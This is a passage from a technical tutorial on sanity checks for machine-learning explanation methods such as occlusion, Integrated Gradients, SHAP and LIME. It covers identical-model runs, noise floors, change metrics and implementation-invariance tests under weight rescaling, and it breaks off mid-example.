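# Sanity checks for explanation methods: identical-model runs, invariance tests, and whether explanation changes track behaviour changes

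## Explanation methods and tests with a known answer

An explanation method, or explainer, takes a machine-learning model and one of its inputs and returns an account of what in the input mattered to the output. The account is usually an attribution, a list with one score per input feature. For a model that rates loan applications, the features might be income and existing debt. For an image classifier, they are pixels, and software normally displays the scores over the image as a heat map, called a saliency map. Engineers use attributions to find faults in a model. US law requires creditors who turn down an applicant to state their principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines one bank's proposal for picking those reasons from attribution scores.

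Explanation software can fail without any visible sign. A programmer can load the wrong weights, or scale the inputs differently for two models, and still get a normal-looking heat map. Some methods also depend very little on the model they are supposed to explain. Sanity checks test for these failures using cases where at least part of the right answer is known in advance. For example, there is no difference to explain between two copies of the same model.

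### Occlusion and the baseline

Occlusion is the easiest explainer to write down. Let $f(x)$ be the score that a model gives to one chosen class for the input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. Let $b$ be the baseline, a reference input such as the feature means of the training data. Occlusion overwrites a single feature with its baseline value, runs the model again and takes the drop in the score:

$$\phi_j(x) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_j \text{ set to } b_j)$$

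If a loan model gives an applicant a score of 2.0, and 1.4 when we replace the applicant's income with the average income, then income gets an attribution of 0.6. Repeating this for all $d$ features takes $d + 1$ runs of the model, including the original run.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) ran an early version in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. On a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the classifier's top label became "tennis ball".

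Occlusion scores depend on the choice of baseline. For a linear model with weights $w_j$ and baseline values $b_j$, the occlusion score is $w_j(x_j - b_j)$, so a feature that equals its baseline gets zero however large its weight. If the baseline is a black image, black pixels therefore get no credit. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods partly by how they remove a feature, and the options include zeros, blurring, random draws from the data and the output of a generative model. These options are not interchangeable. Blurring, for example, leaves large smooth objects such as mountains in the picture. A comparison of two models therefore has to use the same removal method for both.

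### Gradients, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME

The gradient explainer returns the derivatives $\partial f / \partial x_j$, which measure how fast the score changes as each feature changes slightly. It takes little compute, but it can miss a feature that mattered. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of the one-variable function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the whole output came from $x$.

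Their own method, Integrated Gradients, repairs this by adding up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_j(x) = (x_j - b_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(b + \alpha (x - b))}{\partial x_j} \, d\alpha$$

In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over some 20 to 300 points on the line.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and let $D$ be the set of all features. The attribution of feature $j$ is its average effect over all the orders in which the features could become known:

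$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \left[ v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) \right]$$

The number of subsets in the sum doubles with each added feature, so most implementations approximate it. For a linear model with independent features, the sum reduces to $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$, which is also the result of occlusion with the mean as the baseline.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), approximates a model near a given input with a sparse linear model. It runs the original model on many randomly perturbed copies of the input and fits the linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the input. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same model may not agree exactly.

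Some of these explainers have a bookkeeping property called completeness:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \phi_j(x) = f(x) - f(b)$$

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. Integrated Gradients has this property. SHAP also has it, under the name "local accuracy", with the model's average output in place of $f(b)$. Gradients don't have it, and occlusion and LIME generally don't either.

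Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being in error, even on a function of two features, because they measure different things. Take $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, where the output is 1. Integrated Gradients gives $(1, 0)$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, because the output rises only when the second feature is added, and either feature can be second. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this example, acknowledge that preferring one of these two answers is "somewhat subjective". Occlusion gives $(1, 1)$, because removing either feature brings the output to zero, so its scores add up to 2 although the output changed by 1.

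### Why a convincing picture is weak evidence

Researchers distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to a person, from its faithfulness, or how well it matches what the model does. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a plausible explanation as one that seems coherent whether or not it is correct. With images, plausibility is easy to mistake for faithfulness, because a viewer who sees a bird in the photograph expects the heat map to cover the bird, and any procedure that picks out the bird's outline will meet that expectation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* with an edge detector, which involves no model but produces pictures much like some saliency maps.

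An explanation can also look wrong when it describes the model correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The fault was in the training data, where "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A reader who judged the explanation by its plausibility would have wrongly blamed LIME.

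An explanation usually can't be checked against the true one, because the true one isn't available. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that the decision process is not directly observable, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on its own assumptions. One popular proxy is to delete the features with the highest scores and check that the model's output falls. But Sundararajan and colleagues objected that a photograph with its top pixels scrambled is unlike anything in the network's training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. They could not think of an empirical evaluation that would distinguish a faulty explanation method from a faulty model or from damage done by the perturbation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this concern in its definition of faithfulness, which requires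 that an attribution predict the effect of changes to the input and that training have prepared the model for changes of that kind.

The proxies also conflict. Shanklin and colleagues consider three established criteria: whether the scores predict small changes in output, whether the top features alone suffice to keep the prediction, and whether deleting those features destroys it. They show that any two of these criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Practitioners face a related problem in their daily work. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction.

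Tests with a known answer avoid part of this difficulty. The tester needs to know only how an explanation should behave after a particular change, or after no change, not the true explanation of the prediction.

### Measuring change between two models

Many of these tests compare two models, A and B, on the same inputs. They may be an old and a new version of one product, or a trained network and a scrambled copy of it. Three quantities describe what changed:

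$$\Delta\phi(x) = \phi_B(x) - \phi_A(x), \qquad \Delta f(x) = f_B(x) - f_A(x), \qquad \Delta \mathrm{acc} = \mathrm{acc}_B - \mathrm{acc}_A$$

The attribution change $\Delta\phi$ has one entry per feature, the output change $\Delta f$ is one number per input, and the accuracy change is one number for a whole labelled test set. A large output change can leave accuracy the same if the score doesn't cross the model's decision threshold.

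Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, use the first two of these definitions with occlusion. They use the same baseline for both models and explain the score for the same class, the one model B predicts. If the class differed between models, $\Delta f$ might subtract a score for "cat" from a score for "dog". They also use the same explainer for both models. This matters just as much, since 24 of the 25 practitioners whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed said that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable.

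To say how big an attribution change is, a tester has to boil the list down to one number. The plainest choice is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes:

$$\lVert \Delta\phi \rVert_1 = \sum_{j} \lvert \phi_{B,j} - \phi_{A,j} \rvert$$

It keeps the units of the model's score, so a model that merely doubles all its scores shows a large L1 change.

Top-k overlap looks only at which features lead. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the sets of the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores, Krishna and colleagues compute

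$$\mathrm{overlap}_k = \frac{\lvert T_A \cap T_B \rvert}{k}$$

whereas Hemmat and Fatemi divide by the size of the union $\lvert T_A \cup T_B \rvert$, a ratio known as the Jaccard index. Two top-ten lists that share eight features score 0.80 on one version and 0.67 on the other. The number of features matters too. On a dataset with 13 of them, such as the Wine data in *Delta-Audit*, any two top-ten lists share at least seven, so even unrelated explanations get a Jaccard index of 0.54 or more.

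Spearman rank correlation compares the full ordering. With $r_j$ as the difference between the ranks of feature $j$ in the two attributions, and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_j r_j^2}{d(d^2 - 1)}$$

which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The tester must decide whether to rank the signed scores or their absolute values. For the attributions $(3, -2, 1)$ and $(3, 2, -1)$ the absolute ranking gives a perfect 1, while the signed ranking gives 0.5. Adebayo and colleagues report both.

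Jensen–Shannon divergence treats an attribution as a set of shares. Let $p$ be the absolute scores of A divided by their sum, $q$ the same for B, and $m = \tfrac12(p + q)$. Then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac12 \sum_j p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{m_j} + \tfrac12 \sum_j q_j \ln \frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

This is 0 when the shares agree and at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. It does not depend on signs or overall size, so it is also 0 when B's scores are exactly twice A's.

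For heat maps there is also the structural similarity index, SSIM, which image engineers use to judge how alike two pictures are. Inside each small window of the two maps it compares the means $\mu$, the variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{AB}$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B + c_1)(2\sigma_{AB} + c_2)}{(\mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2 + c_1)(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + c_2)}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, and the average over all windows is 1 for identical maps. Unlike the other measures, this average depends on where the pixels lie, so a shared outline can raise the similarity of two maps from very different models.

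### Two linear models

Let model A be $f_A = 2x_1$ and model B be $f_B = x_1 + x_2$, with baseline $(0, 0)$. Because both models are linear, occlusion and Integrated Gradients both give each feature an attribution equal to its weight times its value. SHAP gives the same result if its reference is the zero input.

| Input | Attribution, A | Attribution, B | Δφ | Δf | L1 change | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
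| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, +1) | 0 | 2 | 0.22 |
| (2, 0) | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | −2 | 2 | 0 |

At $(1, 1)$ both models output 2, but A uses only $x_1$ while B uses both features, and the attribution change of $(-1, +1)$ correctly reflects this difference. At $(2, 0)$ both models rely on $x_1$ alone, but B gives it half the weight, so the output falls from 4 for A to 2 for B. The L1 attribution change is 2 at both points, so the same amount of attribution change can accompany either no output change or a large one, even when the calculations are correct.

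The pattern holds for every input. Since $\Delta\phi = (-x_1, x_2)$, the L1 change is $\lvert x_1 \rvert + \lvert x_2 \rvert$, while the output change is $x_2 - x_1$. When both features are positive, their contributions add in the L1 change but offset each other in the output change. Metrics that relate the explanation change to the output change, such as their correlation across inputs or the gap between $\sum_j \Delta\phi_j$ and $\Delta f$, need to account for this.

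The changes a tester sees depend on both the distance and the explainer. Jensen–Shannon divergence detects the new division of credit at $(1, 1)$ but misses the halved weight at $(2, 0)$. It is undefined at $(0, 2)$, because A's attribution there is $(0, 0)$ and has no shares to compute. The plain gradient is $(2, 0)$ for A and $(1, 1)$ for B at every input, so it shows a change of $(-1, +1)$ even at $(2, 0)$.

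A change in a model's output does not always change its accuracy. Suppose the models classify an input as "yes" whenever the score exceeds 1. Then both classify both inputs as "yes", and accuracy on these two inputs cannot change, even though one output halved. With a threshold of 3, the models disagree at $(2, 0)$, which A classifies as "yes" and B as "no". Whether B is then more or less accurate than A depends on the true label, and the attributions contain no information about that label.

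### Three kinds of test

In a null test, the tester sets up a comparison with no true difference, so any difference the pipeline reports is an artefact. The simplest null test is the identical-model run, which compares model A with itself. Every $\Delta\phi$ should be zero. If LIME's random sampling or a mismatch in preprocessing instead produces an L1 change of 0.3, that figure is the noise floor, and a change of similar size between two different models is only weak evidence of a real difference.

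An invariance test makes a change that should either leave the explanation as it was or alter it in an exactly known way. For example, rewriting $2x_1$ as $x_1 + x_1$ changes a model's code but not its outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that the attributions should then stay the same, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Doubling the model's output, however, should double each occlusion score.

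In a must-change test, the tester alters the model so heavily that any explanation that depends on it must change. Adebayo and colleagues start with a linear model, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the explanation. For a deep network, they replace the learned weights with random ones. The tester then knows that the explanation should change but not what it should become, and needs the noise floor to judge whether it changed enough. How much a given alteration should matter is debatable. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of the failures Adebayo and colleagues reported may be artefacts of the tasks they chose.

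An explainer that returns the same picture for every model and input will show a difference of exactly zero in an identical-model run. It will also pass every invariance test in which the right answer is "no change". On these null tests alone, it would beat any genuine explainer that relies on sampling. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the general rule that a check must be able to refute an explanation, and a null test cannot refute the constant picture. A must-change test can. If the model $2x_1$ is replaced with $2x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, the attribution should change from $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$, but the constant explainer's output stays the same. Both kinds of test are needed, because an explainer that returns new random numbers on every call passes the must-change test and fails the null test.

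Even together, these tests miss some errors. If a programmer's list of feature names doesn't match the order of the data columns, the software can report the two scores in the wrong order. For $2x_1$ at $(1, 1)$, it then returns $(0, 2)$ instead of $(2, 0)$. The identical-model run still gives zero, a doubled model gives doubled scores, the swap to $2x_2$ produces a large change, and the scores satisfy completeness. To find this error, the tester has to run the explainer on a model simple enough to work out the attribution by hand, and compare the scores feature by feature.

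## Running the pipeline on two identical models

An identical-model run uses the same code as a real comparison. The tester loads one model as both A and B, runs the same inputs through both, and computes every metric in the final table. Loading, preprocessing and explanation should run separately for each side, because comparing a single attribution with itself will show zero difference even if those steps are faulty.

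| Quantity | Expected reading |
|---|---|
| Output change and accuracy change | 0 |
| L1 attribution change | 0 |
| Gap between $\sum_j \Delta\phi_j$ and $\Delta f$ | 0 |
| Top-k overlap (either version) | 1 |
| Spearman correlation of the two attributions | 1; undefined if all features tie |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0; undefined if all scores are 0 |
| SSIM | 1 |
| Coupling: correlation of $\lVert\Delta\phi\rVert_1$ with $\lvert\Delta f\rvert$ across inputs | undefined |
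| Share of the attribution change that falls on the top features | undefined |

With a deterministic explainer on a single machine, two identical models should get exactly the same explanations, so an average overlap of 0.98 would indicate a fault to track down.

Hemmat and Fatemi report their identical runs in one sentence, giving a top-ten overlap of about 1 and a divergence of about 0, which they describe as "confirming implementation correctness". They don't name the model or dataset, give the number of runs, or say whether "identical" meant one fitted model or two. Occlusion involves no sampling, and they fixed their seeds, so one model compared with itself should have given exactly 1 and 0. "About 0" is hard to interpret without an exact figure, because the Delta-Audit documentation lists an expected divergence of 0.01 to 0.3. A divergence of 0.004, for example, could be reported as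 "about 0" but would be 40% of the lower end of that range.

### Metrics that become undefined

A Pearson correlation divides the covariance of two quantities by the product of their standard deviations. In a perfect identical-model run, the attribution change and the output change are zero for every input, so their correlation, the coupling, is 0/0. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, returns NaN ("not a number") and issues a warning. Replacing the NaN with 0 would mislead readers into thinking that the models changed and the explanations did not track the change.

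Metrics that describe where attributions changed have the same problem. Hemmat and Fatemi divide each feature's absolute change by the total change and skip any input whose total is zero. In an identical-model run every total is zero, so they would skip every input and average over an empty list. Another of their metrics is a ratio of two attribution changes, with a small constant added to the denominator. In an identical-model run this ratio is 0, which looks like a measured result even though both changes are zero.

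The code should keep the NaN and report how many inputs it skipped. It also needs a separate rule for zero change. Hemmat and Fatemi suggest treating an update as benign if, among other conditions, its coupling is below 0.2. In most programming languages NaN < 0.2 is false, so a program that applied this rule literally would not classify a change between two identical models as benign.

Values that are almost zero cause more trouble than exact zeros. SciPy has a second warning for nearly constant data, but it applies only when the spread is tiny relative to the mean. Rounding errors around $10^{-16}$ that vary from input to input can therefore produce an ordinary-looking correlation with no warning. With occlusion, that correlation is likely to be high, because every occlusion score contains $f(x)$, so a rounding error in $f(x)$ enters both the output change and all $d$ attribution changes.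 If every model run has an independent Gaussian error, the coupling for 30 features is about 0.92, however small the errors are. To prevent this, the tester can set a tolerance in advance and treat smaller differences as zero.

### Four grades of "identical"

| Models A and B | What a difference can point to |
|---|---|
| The same object in memory | Unequal settings on the two sides, random sampling, hardware |
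| A model and its saved and reloaded copy | Also a faulty save, missing preprocessing or lower numerical precision |
| Two trainings with the same seed | Also randomness in training that the seed does not control |
| Two trainings with different seeds | Also real differences between two trained models |

A tester can check that a model stays the same throughout an experiment by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from its parameters, from before and after. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, hashed every split and leaf value of a random forest and got the same hash before and after computing all the explanations.

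A hash of the parameters doesn't cover preprocessing, but SHAP's completeness property can help check it. SHAP scores plus the average output must equal the model's output, so anyone with two saved explanations can recover the outputs and compare them. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for separate runs on the same inputs. The recovered probabilities differed by as much as 0.216 for one neural network but matched up to rounding for the tree models. They concluded that they could not attribute the differences between that network's explanations to the explainer's settings alone.

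Retraining with the same seed may not reproduce a model. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, cite earlier work in which training one image network repeatedly under identical settings gave substantially different parameters. A new seed, however, sometimes changes nothing. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) notes that boosted trees are deterministic unless training subsamples rows or columns.

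Retraining a model with a new seed measures training variance, so a large difference between the two models' explanations is not evidence of a bug. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, an early study of this variance, also compared models with themselves. They trained four networks of the same design to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the seed, and compared the networks' SHAP values. One measure was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They also trained a classifier to tell which of two models a set of SHAP values came from.

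| Comparison | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | p-value | Divergence (maximum 1) | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with itself | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Two models with different seeds | 0.89–0.99 | rounded to 0 | 0.73–0.82 | 97–98% |

The caption of Watson and colleagues' results table gives every p-value as 0, but the text excludes self-comparisons, where a statistic of 0 implies a p-value of 1. The other p-values were too small for the software to represent. Watson and colleagues could not use them to tell which pair differed more, so they based their consistency score on the classifier. The score runs from 0, when the classifier always identifies the model, to 1, when it can only guess. Changing the seed alone gave scores below 0.07 for the single neural networks on the digit task and 0.94 for support vector machines, an older type of model.

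The self-comparisons show that a constant offset in the comparison code did not cause the large readings for other pairs. They don't show how much SHAP varies between runs, because a statistic of exactly 0 requires two matching sets of scores. A consistency score near 0 doesn't mean that the explanations differ greatly, because a classifier can separate two models on a small but systematic difference.

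### Explainers that use random numbers

*Green LIME* (2025) points out that LIME draws a different random sample on every run unless the user sets a seed. The tester should therefore do the identical-model run both with the same seed on each side and with different seeds. If the seeds match, the difference between the explanations should be exactly zero, and any other result means that the seed does not control all the randomness. The difference measured with different seeds is the noise floor.

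The same-seed run is worth doing even when the software has a seed setting. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by running the model on many subsets of the features, filling in the missing features from a set of background rows. When there are too many subsets to run, it samples them, and Hwang and colleagues found that the seed setting for this sampling had no effect.

They also measured how much the choice of background rows matters. They kept each trained model fixed and explained every test input five times, each time with a different random draw of 100 rows. On a credit dataset with ten features, two explanations of the same neural network prediction had different leading features in 42.9% of cases. On two smaller datasets, the usual leading feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs.

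The size of the attribution change was a poor indicator of changes in feature ranking. Hwang and colleagues compared the straight-line distance between each pair of explanations with the distance expected between two randomly generated ones, and almost none exceeded it. A tiny change can reorder features with similar scores, so a low noise floor for L1 does not imply a stable ranking, and each metric needs its own floor.

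A less noisy explainer is not necessarily more accurate. Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the random rows with cluster centres that summarise the training data. The explanations then varied much less between runs, but on the credit data they were roughly three to eight times as far from the explanation based on the full training set as those from random rows.

Some explainers have no sampling noise. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) ran TreeSHAP, an algorithm for tree models, ten times on the same input and measured a variance of 0.000. KernelSHAP's variance was 0.007 on a fixed model and 0.145 between different models. In that setting, explainer noise could explain only a small part of the disagreement between models.

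### Hardware and language models

A model's output can vary even when its code uses no random numbers. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum of 0.0043 is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1.0 one at a time, each is lost in rounding and the total stays at 1.0.

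Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they process together (the batch size). *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites an analysis in which the company Thinking Machines Lab identifies this dependence on batch size as a primary reason language-model services look non-deterministic to users.

Yuan and colleagues ran four language models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so each model should in theory have given the same answers every time. But for one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. In the 32-bit format FP32, the standard deviation was zero. When two tokens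 have nearly equal probabilities, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards.

For this reason, an identical-model run on a language model should explain the probability of a fixed token after a fixed text. Fu and colleagues took the same precaution. They ran prompts repeatedly, batched with different other prompts each time, and compared the runs only up to the point where the generated texts diverged. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 and 1 varied much less. A noise floor measured only on confident predictions would therefore be too low for uncertain ones.

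FP32 reduces the variation but needs more memory and computing time. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) proposes a less resource-intensive intervention that reduces the differences between numerical formats but doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Where exact repetition is impractical, the tester can measure the remaining variation and include it in the noise floor.

### How large the noise floor should be

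Suppose the true attribution of feature $j$ is $\phi_j$, and each run returns it with a Gaussian error of mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Two independent runs on the same model give

$$\Delta\phi_j = (\phi_j + e_{B,j}) - (\phi_j + e_{A,j}) = e_{B,j} - e_{A,j}$$

The true attribution cancels. The variances of the two errors add, so $\Delta\phi_j$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The average absolute value of a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, which here gives $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ per feature. Summing over $d$ features,

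$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta\phi \rVert_1 = \frac{2d\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

For 30 features and $\sigma = 0.05$, the expected L1 change is about 1.69, even though the two models are identical. With 64 features and the same error, it would be 3.61, so L1 changes are not directly comparable between datasets with different numbers of features.

If the errors are also independent between features, the L1 change varies around 1.69 with a standard deviation of about 0.23. Roughly 5% of identical runs would then exceed 2.08 on a single input. The average over 100 inputs varies much less and would rarely exceed 1.73, so single inputs and averages need separate thresholds.

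Subtracting the noise floor from an observed L1 change does not recover the true change. If one feature's attribution really changes by 0.1, twice the error of a single run, the expected L1 change rises only from 1.69 to 1.74, an increase well within the normal variation for one input. Comparing features one at a time or averaging several runs makes such a change easier to see. Averaging 25 runs of each model shrinks the error by a factor of five and lowers the floor to 0.34.

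### Setting a threshold from repeated runs

Real errors are rarely Gaussian and usually differ between features, so measuring the noise floor is safer than calculating it. The tester explains the same model several times with different seeds, computes the metric for every pair of runs, and takes a high percentile, often the 95th, as the threshold. Ten runs give 45 pairs per input, but these carry less information than 45 independent comparisons because the pairs share runs. With a 95th-percentile threshold, about 5% of comparisons between identical models will exceed it, or about 13 of 256 inputs. A share well above 5% is evidence of a real change.

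Patel's experiment shows how a noise floor can alter a conclusion. Patel used a random forest that predicts from census data whether a person earns over $50,000. The experiment tested how age's attribution changes when a person's exact age is replaced by the midpoint of an age band, using six sets of bands. To get the noise floor, Patel explained the original data for 120 people three times with KernelSHAP and five times with LIME. The median change in age's attribution between two runs was 0.00036 for KernelSHAP and 0.00226 for LIME. The two explainers use different units, so each figure applies only to its own method.

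The median KernelSHAP change was 2.4 to 59 times its floor for all six sets of bands, while the median LIME change exceeded its floor for only two. With ten bands of equal width, LIME's attribution changed by 0.0001, about 6% of its floor. Without the repeated runs, we could have mistaken all six LIME results for effects of the banding.

A change below the floor can still be real, as Patel acknowledges. Patel explained the banded and original data with the same seeds, which cancelled much of the sampling error, but calculated the floor from runs with different seeds. Using the same seeds for the floor would not solve this, because the floor would then be zero and any change would count. A better check is to repeat the comparison with several different seeds, each shared by both datasets, and see how much the result varies. Patel did this for KernelSHAP with the coarsest equal-width bands,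 and age's share of the total attribution changed by 0.0517, 0.0516 and 0.0516.

A handful of runs may be enough to estimate an explainer's stability. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reports that its stability estimates for LIME and SHAP depended little on the number of runs, although five runs gave misleading values on one dataset.

### Faults the run catches and misses

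Running the pipeline on two identical models can expose mismatched preprocessing, different baselines, different target classes and unseeded sampling. Repeating the run helps to distinguish unseeded sampling from the other faults, because the difference between the explanations changes each time if sampling is unseeded and stays the same if a setting is wrong.

Whether the run reveals a fault depends on the metric. Take the model $2x_1$ at the input $(1, 1)$, where side A uses the baseline $(0, 0)$ and side B uses $(0.5, 0.5)$. Occlusion returns $(2, 0)$ for A and $(1, 0)$ for B. The L1 change is 1, which reveals the fault. But both sides rank $x_1$ first and assign it all of the attribution, so the top-1 overlap is still 1 and the divergence is still 0. Hemmat and Fatemi cite these two kinds of metric as evidence of a correct implementation.

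Running the pipeline on two identical models can miss faults that affect the real comparison. If the tester copies side A's whole configuration to side B, this removes any mismatch in preprocessing, so the test can't detect it. The tester should replace only the model and leave the rest of each side as it will be in the real comparison. Even then, the test can miss a program that explains each model's own predicted class instead of the same class for both. Identical models predict the same class, so this error appears only when two different models disagree.

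The run also can't detect an error that affects both sides equally, such as a wrong feature order or an explainer that ignores the model. Nor can it detect a typo that makes the program explain model A twice and label the second result "B". With that typo, the attribution change is zero in the identical-model run and in every later comparison. Loading a model B that is known to behave very differently exposes the mistake, because the attribution change stays at zero.

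## Changes that should leave an explanation as it was

An identical-model run compares two copies of a model with the same weights, so it can't show whether an explainer's results depend on those particular weights as well as on the function they compute. To find out, the tester can change one copy's weights in a way that leaves its output the same for every input.

### Rewriting a network without changing its function

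The simplest rewrite puts the hidden units of a layer in a different order and moves their weights with them. Another uses the ReLU, the function $\max(0, z)$ that many networks apply at each hidden unit. For any $c > 0$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so a unit with incoming weights $w$, bias $\beta$ and outgoing weight $v$ satisfies

$$v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + \beta) = \frac{v}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w \cdot x + c\,\beta)$$

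The bias needs the factor $c$ too, as the algebra in *ElliCE* (2026) makes explicit. A tester who forgets it has changed the function.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes further rewrites. One adds a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero. Another duplicates a unit and halves the outgoing weights of both copies. A third changes the first-layer weights only in directions in which the data never vary. The third is unsuitable here because it preserves the outputs only on the data. For example, if $x_1 = x_2$ in every row of a dataset, the models $2x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$ agree on every row, but their occlusion attributions at $(1, 1)$ are $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, respectively. Both attributions are correct, because occlusion also runs the models on inputs where the two features differ.

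Rounding can change a network's outputs even when a rewrite is mathematically exact. Reordering or duplicating units changes the order of additions. Scaling by a power of two is safer because it normally changes only a floating-point number's exponent, not its digits. In either case, the tester should compare the outputs before looking at any explanation. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) includes this check in its audit procedure and treats the audit as invalid if the outputs differ by more than numerical error.

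Kim audits gradients with respect to a model's weights. Engineers use these gradients to rank the model's internal parts. When the ReLU unit above is active, the gradient with respect to the input is $vw$ before the rescaling and $(v/c)(cw) = vw$ after it. But the gradient with respect to the incoming weights changes from $vx$ to $vx/c$, and the gradient with respect to the outgoing weight grows by a factor of $c$. A large $c$ can therefore make a unit look arbitrarily important.

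The same thing happens in attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words feed into the current one. Their scores depend on the product of two weight matrices, so multiplying one by $c$ and the other by $1/c$ doesn't change the output. Kim rescaled heads this way in 66 audits of text classifiers and ranked the heads by gradient size before and after. In the median audit, one head was in the top three both times. Kim also used the rankings to choose which heads to delete. In the most extreme of 14 such audits, two versions of one sentiment classifier made identical predictions before the deletions, but afterwards one was 50.92% accurate and the other 94.84%. Ranking heads by how much deleting each one affected the output gave the same ranking for both versions.

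*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives a similar result for hidden units ranked by the variance of their activations. Rescaling multiplies a unit's variance by $c^2$ but leaves its effect on the model's scores unchanged.

### Implementation invariance

Implementation invariance requires two networks to receive identical attributions if their outputs are equal for all inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution means dividing credit for the output among the inputs, a definition that does not refer to the network's internals. If a network has more parameters than it needs, training can also produce the same function with different parameter values, and the explanation should not depend on which values training produced.

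Whether an explainer satisfies the axiom depends on what information it uses.

| Explainer | Information used | Implementation invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Integrated Gradients | Gradients with respect to the input | Yes |
| Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP | Outputs on altered inputs | Yes, given the same random draws |
| DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Activations of hidden units | Not in general |
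| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Structure of the trees and row counts at each split | No |

The condition about random draws comes from *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025), whose explainer uses random sampling. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) adds that the axiom compares two models under the same explanation set-up, so a difference caused by using different baselines doesn't mean the explainer violates the axiom.

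DeepLIFT and LRP pass credit backwards through the network layer by layer. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline and multiplies by the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. Sundararajan and colleagues trace the failure to the chain rule of calculus, which holds for gradients but not in general for finite differences of this kind. These two networks compute the same function:

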